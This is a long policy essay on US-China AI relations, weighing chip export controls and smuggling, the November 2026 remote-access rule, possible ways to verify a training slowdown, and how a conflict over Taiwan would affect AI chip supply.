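Export controls do not appear to rule out cooperation between the United States and China. The United States tightened its chip controls in October 2023, and a month later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. The two countries held their first official talks on the subject in Geneva in May 2024 (DefenseScoop, 2024).

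| Date | American chip policy | AI diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls | None at official level |
| October–November 2023 | Controls tightened | Leaders agree to hold talks |
| May 2024 | | First official talks, in Geneva |
| December 2025 | H200 sales cleared | |
| May 2026 | | China announces a new dialogue |
| June 2026 | Loopholes closed | |
| September 2026 | | Leaders agree on an incident channel |
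| 16 November 2026 | Remote access restricted | |
| 19 November 2026 | | Leaders meet in Shenzhen |

Looser controls didn't bring talks quickly either. The Trump administration began approving H20 sales in August 2025, but the first official talks devoted only to AI in Trump's second term came in September 2026, according to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). China announced the new dialogue five months after the H200 decision (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). This timing is consistent with the idea that loosening controls improves relations, but a simpler explanation is that AI had become much more powerful and both governments had more to worry about. That would also explain why there were no official talks before 2022.

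Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced the most concrete result so far. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet again by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the fact sheet did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. China confirmed both agreements in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua kept calling it artificial intelligence.

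A hotline for AI incidents is a modest achievement, but there is a good case for one. In the newsletter AI Safety in China, a Chinese expert warns that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. She considers a sweeping cooperation framework unrealistic and favours narrow projects such as a hotline. During the earlier round of talks, China-US Focus questioned the value of an AI incident channel because previous crisis channels between the two countries had worked badly.

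The November rule tested these arrangements almost at once. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips and required licences for those going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. China's foreign ministry called this "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked for consultation (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)).

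Xi went ahead with the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that he greeted Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. Bessent had led the American side in the September talks, and Rhodium Group reports that his department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. Beijing was therefore willing to discuss AI safety with one of the officials most responsible for the restriction it was protesting.

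In Shenzhen, Washington resisted broader rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Xi gives up little by taking this position, since rules that slowed everyone would suit the country that is behind. Still, if anger over chip controls were the main obstacle to cooperation, we would expect the resistance to come from Beijing.

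The controls may still harm cooperation. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* judged in May that Beijing wanted to forestall new tariffs and export controls, so some of its willingness to talk may be an attempt to get better terms on trade. In a Brookings interview about the earlier talks, one participant said they rested on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Mutual interest may be enough for a hotline, but a deal to slow down would require each side to believe that the other was complying. Without the controls, the two governments might have gone further by now. The talks held so far show that controls do not make talks impossible, but it is still unclear whether they make a serious agreement less likely.

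Bessent said he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is in tension with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which anything that reveals how close the race is can make it more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues also recommend building trust to reduce enmity, and warn that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Testing methods reveal much less than test results do, so sharing them seems worth the risk.

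### Pressure from American rivals

In the model, the leader's lead is its margin over the second-best team, which is probably American. Armstrong and colleagues suggest letting enmity differ between teams as one refinement. The leader would then have to keep every rival from gambling, so its safety would be the lowest ratio of lead to enmity across its rivals.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that dropping all precautions would gain a developer 12 months. The leader is one month ahead of an American rival, with enmity of 0.2, and six months ahead of a Chinese rival, with enmity of 1. The American rival limits the leader's safety to 1/12 ÷ 0.2, or about 0.42, and the Chinese rival limits it to 6/12 ÷ 1, or 0.5. The leader's safety therefore can't exceed 0.42, and holding China back another three months would not raise that limit.

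An export control can still improve safety in this example. If the Chinese rival were only two months behind, it would limit the leader's safety to 0.17. Lengthening the lag to five months raises safety to 0.42, but beyond that the American rival is the limit. Raising safety further would require a law or an agreement that eased competition within the United States. If that halved the American rival's enmity, the Chinese rival would become the limit again, and a longer lag would again improve safety. This supports Amodei's view that controls on China and rules for American companies work best together. It also means the controls may already have provided most of the safety they can provide alone.

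Amodei acknowledges that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" but thinks a race to the top can counteract it. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practices. The model doesn't include this effect, because precautions give its teams no advantage in the race. If Amodei is right, the model overestimates the danger from American competition, though he runs one of the competitors and offers no measurements.

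America's lead over China has so far not weakened the political case against regulating American companies, though supporters of the controls expect it to. In September, with American developers about six months ahead, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

### Telling the two kinds of race apart

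Because AI progress encourages both racing and export controls, an increase in Chinese effort after a new rule is weak evidence that the rule caused it. Chip rules are also only one source of friction between the two countries. In October 2026 the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and Beijing protested again (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)).

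The November rule is a better test than the October 2022 rule because its exact date had more to do with politics in Washington than with any sudden advance in AI. It followed a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with a firm suspected of supplying China, and Rhodium Group describes it as the Treasury taking over policy from the Commerce Department. If China's behaviour changes sharply in the months after November, without a major new model or accident to explain it, the rule is a plausible cause.

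More money for Chinese fabs would be weak evidence that export controls made the race more dangerous, because Beijing already wanted chip independence. Stronger evidence would be an order to pool the country's chips at one developer, shorter safety tests before release, or a refusal to use the incident channel.

Comparing Chinese developers would also help show whether the rule makes companies cut corners. If it does, those that rented most of their compute abroad should shorten their safety testing more than those that trained on chips they owned. If both groups shorten it equally, general competition is the more likely cause. Similarly, American companies driven mainly by fear of China should rush after an impressive Chinese release, while those driven by rivals at home should rush after an American one.

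Repealing a control is a less reliable test. The rule could become part of a bargain between Trump and Xi, who are due to meet again in Miami in December and whose trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If Washington dropped the rule and Beijing then reduced its efforts, that would be good evidence that the rule had been driving them. But if Beijing's efforts continued unchanged, the rule might still have been responsible, because a government that has lost its chip supply once has reason to expect to lose it again.

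## What smuggling, rented computing and changing rules show about governing compute

"Compute can be governed" could refer to any of four abilities: denying chips to a buyer, detecting the chips that reach that buyer anyway, controlling who uses chips over a network, or keeping a rule in place. The United States has done fairly well at denying chips and badly at keeping newer rules in place. It has been better at detecting suspicious trade than at acting on it, and it began to control remote access only in November 2026.

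### How many restricted chips reach China

Diversion is the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) quotes Belfield's view that most assessments found diversion "relatively small and insignificant". Estimates from late 2026 are much larger.

Nanos and colleagues, of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips, about five times the power that Huawei's Horinger campus can supply to its AI equipment. If we roughly assume that each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million chips.

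SemiAnalysis seems to get its estimate mainly by taking the number of chips that leave the countries that make them and subtracting the number it can find in data centres outside China. Every year, many more chips leave than it finds. A small percentage error in either total can cause a large percentage error in the difference. If data centres outside China held 30 gigawatts of Nvidia chips (an invented figure) and the firm had overlooked 5% of them, that mistake alone would make 1.5 gigawatts of chips appear to be missing. The firm also relies partly on private data that it sells to subscribers, so outsiders cannot check the whole calculation.

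They can check its second method, which uses public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. This ratio proves little about smuggling by itself, because Taiwan records the next country a shipment goes to, while China records where the goods were made. A legal server that travels through Malaysia creates the same mismatch.

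The prices are better evidence. In 2026 the average server on the Malaysian and Indonesian routes was worth $350,000 to $450,000, more than the average server sent to the United States. Ordinary servers cost far less, so many of these must have contained AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. They acknowledge that the customs category includes ordinary servers, and some of the AI servers may have held chips that the US government had licensed, such as the H20. On the other hand, their total leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and they believe the largest source of diverted chips is re-export from the United States.

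Amodei thought smugglers would struggle to hide a trade of this size. If the SemiAnalysis figure is roughly right, he was correct, because the trade appears in statistics that anyone can download, but it continued anyway.

The controls have made chips scarce in China but have not come close to blocking them completely. American developers still have five to nine times as much compute as Chinese developers, which is a success for a policy meant to slow a rival. But the amount of diversion should lower confidence that governments can keep chips from a determined buyer, especially among people who previously thought diversion was insignificant.

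### The Megaspeed investigation

The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows how long action can take once officials are suspicious. American investigators opened a case in 2024 after seeing signs that it might have routed restricted Nvidia chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company on site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang.

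The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List, a blacklist of buyers who need a licence for American goods. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reports that Megaspeed was still not on the list on 10 November 2026. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and that it had held up the listing for months although Treasury Secretary Bessent and others wanted it. Part of the delay may have a more innocent explanation, because the Justice Department had asked Commerce for the case for a criminal investigation.

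Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other firms on 23 November, seventeen months after the inspection. By then, leaks about a relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had turned the case into a national scandal. At the pace Epoch AI measured, the world's AI computing capacity grows more than fivefold in seventeen months.

The listing does not establish that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the official reason is a "significant risk" of diversion and that the rule contains no claim that any diversion occurred. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, reports that the American and Singaporean investigations are still open. The seven firms now need a licence for every item covered by American export rules, and officials will refuse applications by default.

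What we can learn from the Megaspeed case also depends on which suspicion turns out to be true. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes Megaspeed as suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Shipping restricted chips to China without a licence was already illegal, but renting out chips that stayed in Southeast Asia fell into the gap that the November rule was written to close. If Megaspeed only rented out its chips, the case is weak evidence about smuggling and better evidence of how slowly the rules caught up with the market.

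Either way, it is good evidence that enforcement is slow. The smuggling figures partly reflect the same slowness, so the two are not independent reasons for pessimism.

### The November 2026 rule on rented compute

For nearly twenty years, American regulators did not treat the sale of cloud computing power as an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. A Chinese company could therefore remotely use chips that it could not legally buy. On 12 January 2026, the House passed a bill to give the Bureau of Industry and Security authority over such access (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). In December, Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending legislation.

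The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gets around this gap by regulating the chips in the data centre rather than the rental. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that the exporter knows will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. The requirement also covers compute for companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

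According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, summed over all the chips involved. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, less than 1% of a 100,000-chip training cluster. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several linked buildings.

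The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the limit after it receives its chips needs a licence at that point. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get one, until 17 February 2027. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers and social media users see.

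Two other parts of the rule deal with diversion. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American or American-owned company and the exporter reports the sale. BIS also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

The foundry provisions cover chips that have not yet been made. A fab must presume that an advanced logic die is a restricted AI chip unless adequate evidence shows otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or its parent company is based. The rules are this cautious because Huawei probably obtained its nearly three million dies from TSMC through a front company, Sophgo, according to CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026).

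Businesses reacted within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans for related projects. This is encouraging because businesses reacted before the government had to punish anyone under the rule. But companies would also act this way while waiting to see how strictly officials will enforce it.

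Rented compute should be easier to control than smuggled chips, because a data centre can cut off a customer in an afternoon, while a smuggled chip keeps working for its new owner for years. Operators already record how many chips each customer uses for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable for governance today, though they don't cover chips a company keeps in its own building.

There is still good reason to doubt that the rule will be well enforced. An exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the final use, which includes seeing through shell companies and subsidiaries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises BIS for giving no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five and no measure of whether enforcement is working. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies can still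 legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

BIS will also judge applications case by case, so the rule's effect depends heavily on who is in charge. A future official could grant most applications without changing the rule.

### The H200 decision and other reversals

President Trump approved sales of the H200 to China in December 2025. BIS issued the licensing rule on 13 January 2026, and a presidential proclamation added the 25% charge the next day. CNAS explains that the government collects the charge as an import tariff. The chips must go through an American laboratory for testing on their way from Taiwan to China, so Washington can tax them when they enter the United States. This may be a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

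Nvidia had sold an estimated two million H200s, about 85% of them to Americans, so the rule's cap of half of American purchases would let China buy 850,000. Including a similar AMD chip, the total is almost 900,000 H200 equivalents, more than twice what CNAS expected Chinese fabs to produce in 2026. The government was therefore prepared to license about as much compute as smugglers may have brought in, which was around a million chips.

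Exporters had to certify that the chips would not reach China's military or blacklisted companies. CNAS considers this almost unenforceable, because it depends on Chinese companies screening their own customers, and Chinese law obliges those companies to help the security services. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* agrees that the licences are hard to audit once the chips have arrived. It also says that nobody in Washington had settled what the controls should ultimately achieve, which is a more basic problem.

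The H200 case is evidence about the American government's political will more than its ability to control chips. The government had a control that worked, and it sold an exception. Few of the chips seem to have reached China, but that was mostly Beijing's doing, so Washington deserves no credit for it.

CNAS feared that chipmakers would use the opening to push for sales of even more advanced chips. This had not happened by December 2026, and the November rule tightened controls instead. The H200 policy was still in force, and Rhodium Group lists withdrawing it as a step a stricter government might take. So in the month when a Chinese company began to need a licence to rent H200s in Malaysia, it could still hope for a licence to own them in Shanghai.

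The H200 decision was not an isolated case.

| Measure | Announced | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Withdrawn in May 2025 before companies had to comply |
| Licence requirement for the H20 | Spring 2025 | Government began approving sales by August 2025 |
| Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended in November 2025 |
| H200 sales allowed | December 2025 | Still allowed a year later |
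| Remote access rule | November 2026 | In force since 19 November |

The Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to companies affiliated with blacklisted ones, was in force for about six weeks before it was suspended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, the day the trade truce with China expires. The matching dates are hard to explain unless the rule is partly a bargaining chip.

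The American government can evidently keep a broad policy for years, as it has with the October 2022 controls. It has been much worse at keeping the additions it made after January 2025, none of which was fully in effect a year after it was announced.

Another reason for caution is that the November rule originated in the Treasury and the National Security Council, as BIS confirmed in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. Because one department wrote the rule during a scandal and another must enforce it, the rule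 may not outlast public interest in the scandal.

### Bills before Congress

A law is harder to reverse than a regulation because Congress has to vote to repeal it. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips sent abroad to have some way to check whether they have been diverted. The Commerce Department would choose from options that include inspections, company statements, and chips that answer a signal so their location can be checked.

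The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that representatives of Nvidia, an association member, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could do the tracking. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. If his account is right, lawmakers should be wary of relying on chipmakers to tell them what is technically possible.

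Negotiators are considering the act as part of the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved their versions of it (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The final text was due in December. Congress was still weighing the chip provisions on 3 December, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

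*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) raises two objections to the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The first is that its inspections are "periodic", which gives cheaters time to move chips before inspectors arrive, whereas nuclear inspectors can come at short notice. The second is that the Commerce Department would have a year to impose the bill's requirement. If the bill passed in December 2026, chips might keep leaving factories without the mechanism it requires until December 2027, by which time the AI Futures Project expects AI to have replaced the best human researchers. Rehman has no legal training, but both points follow from the bill's wording.

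### From denying chips to checking a slowdown

If the United States enforced its export controls perfectly, it would know that China had few American chips, but not whether an American developer was using its own chips to train a dangerous system. A safety regime has to be able to find that out, which the export controls were never designed to do.

Checking American companies should in some ways be easier than stopping smugglers. Five of these companies own most of the world's AI compute, they keep it in enormous buildings, and the US government has legal power over them. But the government has hardly tried to check them. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs, and the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. A European Union law gives developers extra duties if their training exceeds 10^25 operations. Ansari notes that the law relies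 on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

A mutual slowdown would be harder, because each government would also have to check what the other was doing. Ansari reviews 20 mechanisms that might help and sorts them by how close they are to being ready for use. The table lists the main ones.

| Stage | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, visits by inspectors, analysis of trade data |
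| Needs engineering but no new science | Software checks of a chip's location, a registry of chips, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research, no working prototype | Counters on the chip that inspectors can trust, proof of how a model was trained, built-in off-switches |
| Only an idea | Training runs that start only when several governments approve them cryptographically |

Location checks are the furthest along of the new hardware tools, and CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes them as a key proposal against smuggling. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, because ordinary network delays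 could also explain it. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

A location check shows only where a chip is, not who is using it over a network or what they are doing with it. It would therefore help against diversion but do little to enforce a limit on training.

Inspectors would want each chip to count its own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but engineers built them to find faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's basic software. One proposed design would spread 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip, each of which stops working when its allowance of computation runs out. At 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would together use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Nobody has made such a chip or tested one against a physical attack.

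Proof of training would work more like an audit. The developer would save copies of the model during training, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches to check that the results match. If the developer had falsified 5% of the record, inspectors who reran 60 stretches would catch it about 95% of the time. Rerunning more stretches would not reveal a second training run that the developer never declared.

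Finding undeclared training runs is therefore the central problem for a slowdown, and the older methods are more useful for this. Cottier and Bye estimated the size of Horinger without anyone's permission, and a government with inspectors and access to electricity meters could make much better estimates. Although smuggled chips are hard to find when scattered over many sites, a site large enough for a frontier training run is hard to hide.

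It is harder to tell what the chips inside are doing. Software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but the operators in those tests had no reason to deceive the researchers. Inspectors would also have to count the compute that developers use for experiments, which a rule covering only the final training run would miss.

Ansari thinks hardware checks should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear sites. A state with a good laboratory can break into a single chip, but breaking into thousands without leaving traces would be extremely expensive. Ansari worries more about a hidden flaw added to every chip at the factory.

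The main difficulty with on-chip mechanisms is how long they would take. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to spread them widely. Counting from April 2026, they would be widespread in late 2031 at the earliest. The second stage might go faster, because if compute keeps doubling every seven months and every new chip has the mechanism, chips without it will make up only about 9% of the total after two years. But those chips would still equal the world's entire supply at the start of the rollout, which is enough to train today's most dangerous models many times over.

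These ratings are one author's reading of published work, and secret projects may be further along. Still, nothing in the two lower rows of the table is likely to be ready if AI overtakes the best human researchers in 2027. Any slowdown agreed before 2030 would have to rely on inspectors, power meters and billing records, which would probably catch a very large hidden data centre but not a small one.

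The amount of leakage matters because a safety regime can tolerate far less of it than an export control can. CNAS judged that 900,000 H200s would be enough to train a model as good as the best American ones of January 2026. China remained far behind in total compute despite the smuggling. But if smugglers really brought in about a million chips, and one developer had obtained them all, the same leak could have defeated a safety treaty.

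Some of the four parts of the American record therefore apply to a safety regime better than others. The smuggling figures apply least, because smuggled chips are scattered goods rather than large sites, and treaty inspectors would have China's help in finding them. The reversals apply most, because American companies would fight a limit on their own AI development even harder than they fought the export controls.

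### What would count as success

BIS has not set a target for the November rule, but outsiders can set one. The trade that Nanos and colleagues found in customs data was worth at least $11 billion in 2026. If it fell below, say, $3 billion in 2027 and no new route through other countries replaced it, the controls on diversion would be working. A drop on the Malaysian route alone could mean only that the trade had moved elsewhere.

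The most informative measure of enforcement is the time between an inspection and a decision. In the Megaspeed case, it was 17 months. If officials decided in under seven months, the world's compute would at least not have doubled since the inspection.

The remote access rule will get an early test on 17 February 2027, when existing data centres will need licences. If BIS published how many had applied and how many it had refused, observers could judge whether the rule was a real limit or a formality. If BIS approved nearly every application, the rule would have failed even if it remained in force. A second test will come when the trade truce expires on 10 January, because that is when Washington is most likely to give up the rule in negotiations.

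None of these results would show that governments could verify a slowdown. A direct trial would be better evidence and would not need a treaty. The American government could ask a developer to hide an undeclared training run among its ordinary work, then test whether inspectors could find it using billing records and power data. Finding nine out of ten such runs, including ones designed to look like something else, would be the first solid evidence that inspectors could check a limit on training. The United States and China could then repeat the exercise at one data centre in each country. Success there would be stronger evidence about the prospects for a safety agreement than another year of perfect export enforcement.

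## What a war or blockade over Taiwan would change

TSMC makes most of the world's best AI chips in Taiwan, so a conflict there would be the largest foreseeable chip shock. It would delay AI, might change who leads, and would make the United States and China far more hostile to each other. These effects clearly go beyond timing, whereas a fab fire would only change when AI advances arrive. It is harder to say whether such a conflict would make an AI catastrophe more or less likely.

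### How likely a conflict is

Forecasts from 2026 put most of the risk of an invasion after 2027. In late July, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave an invasion by the end of 2027 a 13% chance, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, a market that uses play money, stood at 32% in May. Together these prices imply about a 22% chance of an invasion in 2028 or 2029 if none happens earlier, though this estimate is rough because the two markets have different traders.

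The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reports that American officials consider an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. Purges have cut the commission that commands China's armed forces from seven active members to two. Beijing also wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government. One official expects 2028 to become "pretty sporty" if the ruling party wins again.

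Manifold's market counts an invasion only if at least 1,000 Chinese troops land to take over the main island, so a blockade would not qualify. Estimates for lesser forms of coercion vary widely. *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, showed a 10% chance of invasion by 2028 as of November 2025. The forecast on a companion question was a 40% chance of a full blockade by 2030, but only 90 people had answered it. *Taiwan*, a note the consultancy Continuum Economics wrote after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, put the chance of an invasion or full blockade in 2027 at 5–10%. The consultancy later raised its estimate for a full quarantine in 2027 or 2028 to 20%. In a quarantine, China's coast guard would control shipping to Taiwan without declaring a blockade.

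### What would happen to the fabs

In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics modelled five scenarios for Taiwan, including an invasion that draws in the United States. Many military targets on the crowded island are close to industry, so even accurate missiles might damage the fabs. Cyberattacks could cut the fabs' power and water, and engineers might refuse to work under siege.

China would probably gain little by capturing Taiwan's chip fabs. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason doubt that Taiwan would blow up the fabs to keep China from using them, because that would damage morale and give America less reason to help. They find sabotage more plausible, since ruining a few parts, such as the plates that carry the circuit patterns, could stop production. The machines also need constant attention from skilled staff and support from ASML, which may not sell its best equipment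 to China. If China still got the fabs working, Yadav and Reason think it might overtake the United States in AI.

A blockade would leave the fabs standing but stop materials from reaching them and chips from leaving. Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing Taiwan's output would remove 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, and that buyers would use up their stocks within weeks. Energy is another weak point. *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, warned that an energy disruption in Taiwan could devastate the world economy, but Taiwan's economic ministry dismissed the concern. If the fabs went idle, Bloomberg Economics thinks restarting exports could take months.

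A negotiated settlement could keep the fabs running while changing who gets the chips. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests China might use a blockade, or seize outlying islands, to extract concessions. Washington might then loosen export controls or give China access to TSMC's or ASML's technology, especially if American leaders did not yet think AI was decisive. Trump has already held back a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan and called it a "negotiating chip", according to The Straits Times. If Taiwan instead accepted Chinese rule without a war, Bloomberg Economics thinks Washington might extend its export controls to the island. The fabs would then lose access to new American tools.

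### How long recovery would take

Estimates of the recovery time range from 20 months to about 15 years, and *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites both. The 20-month estimate is how long other firms would need to catch up with TSMC. The longer one comes from a discussion that predicted microprocessor output would be at early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

Much of the spread comes from differences in what the estimates measure. TSMC needs more than twenty months just to build a fab, so the twenty-month estimate can only be the time rivals with working fabs would need to match TSMC's technology, not the time needed to replace everything Taiwan makes. The 15-year estimate is for the loss of almost the whole Taiwanese industry, including suppliers of specialised materials and engineers whose knowledge nobody has written down. Without those engineers, a finished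 fab might produce mostly faulty chips for years. If most of them survived and could work elsewhere, TSMC's estimate of three to five years for a new fab to reach full output would be a better guide.

AI chip production could recover faster than the rest of the chip industry. By Bloomberg's figures, 38% of advanced logic capacity is outside Taiwan, and AI companies could outbid phone makers for it. But the AI companies would have to redesign their chips for Samsung's or Intel's processes and find somewhere outside Taiwan to package them. They would also need memory from South Korea, whose economy Bloomberg expects to shrink by 23% in a war.

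Suppose a war cut deliveries of new AI chips to a tenth of what companies had planned. The world's AI compute would then double in two years instead of growing about elevenfold, which would put it 17 months behind its usual pace. By the earlier formula, software progress would be about eight months behind. If compute and software matter equally, AI would be about a year behind after two years of war and nearly two years behind after four.

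A blockade that left the fabs intact would cause a shorter delay. If no chips left Taiwan for a year and TSMC then resumed at its earlier output, compute would stay a year behind. If TSMC instead quickly reached the output it had planned for that date, compute would be only two to three months behind after another year. Bloomberg Economics models a year-long blockade for simplicity but expects a real one to end much sooner.

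### Who would have the most compute

A war in Taiwan would not destroy the chips that developers already have, and American companies own most of those chips. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that the United States might therefore keep much of its advantage. China depends on Taiwanese chips too, and in a war Washington would almost certainly block their sale to China and crack down on smuggling.

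A rough calculation supports this for the first year or two. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, of which American developers have 70 and Chinese developers have 10, including three they rent abroad. War would end the rentals and leave China with seven. In a normal year the world would add about 230 units, around 140 of them from Nvidia. Huawei produces about a twenty-fifth as much as Nvidia, or five to six units. Bloomberg assumes that war would leave Chinese industry 30% short of chips. If Huawei's output fell by the same share, China would add about four units and have 11. Even if American developers got no new chips, they would still have more than six times as much compute as Chinese developers, compared with seven times before the war.

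But the lead would not last unless the United States could make its own chips. If Chinese output doubled every year, China would have 19 units after two years, 35 after three and 67 after four, by which point it would almost have caught up. The United States would also lose its leverage over China's chip supply, because it would have no Taiwanese chips to withhold.

The United States would still make some chips, though output might be low for some time. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, noted that even TSMC's Arizona chips had to go back to Taiwan for packaging, and thought real independence from Taiwan was unlikely before 2030. Trump expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by 2029, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* doubts that the new fabs will be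 ready in time to matter, partly because of shortages of workers and water.

### Whether the delay would reduce the risk

Some people who worry about AI risk have sketched an argument that leaves unclear whether a war over Taiwan would raise or lower that risk. An invasion would destroy the fabs and delay powerful AI by perhaps two years, which would lower the risk by giving safety researchers more time. But when the industry is rebuilt, China may have a larger share of the best chips, which would tighten the race and raise the risk again.

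The first steps are fairly sound. The calculation above gives a delay of about two years for a long war, although safety researchers would also be short of chips. The last step is less certain, because China gains ground only if its fabs recover or expand faster than American ones, and existing American chips would probably keep the United States well ahead for the first year or two.

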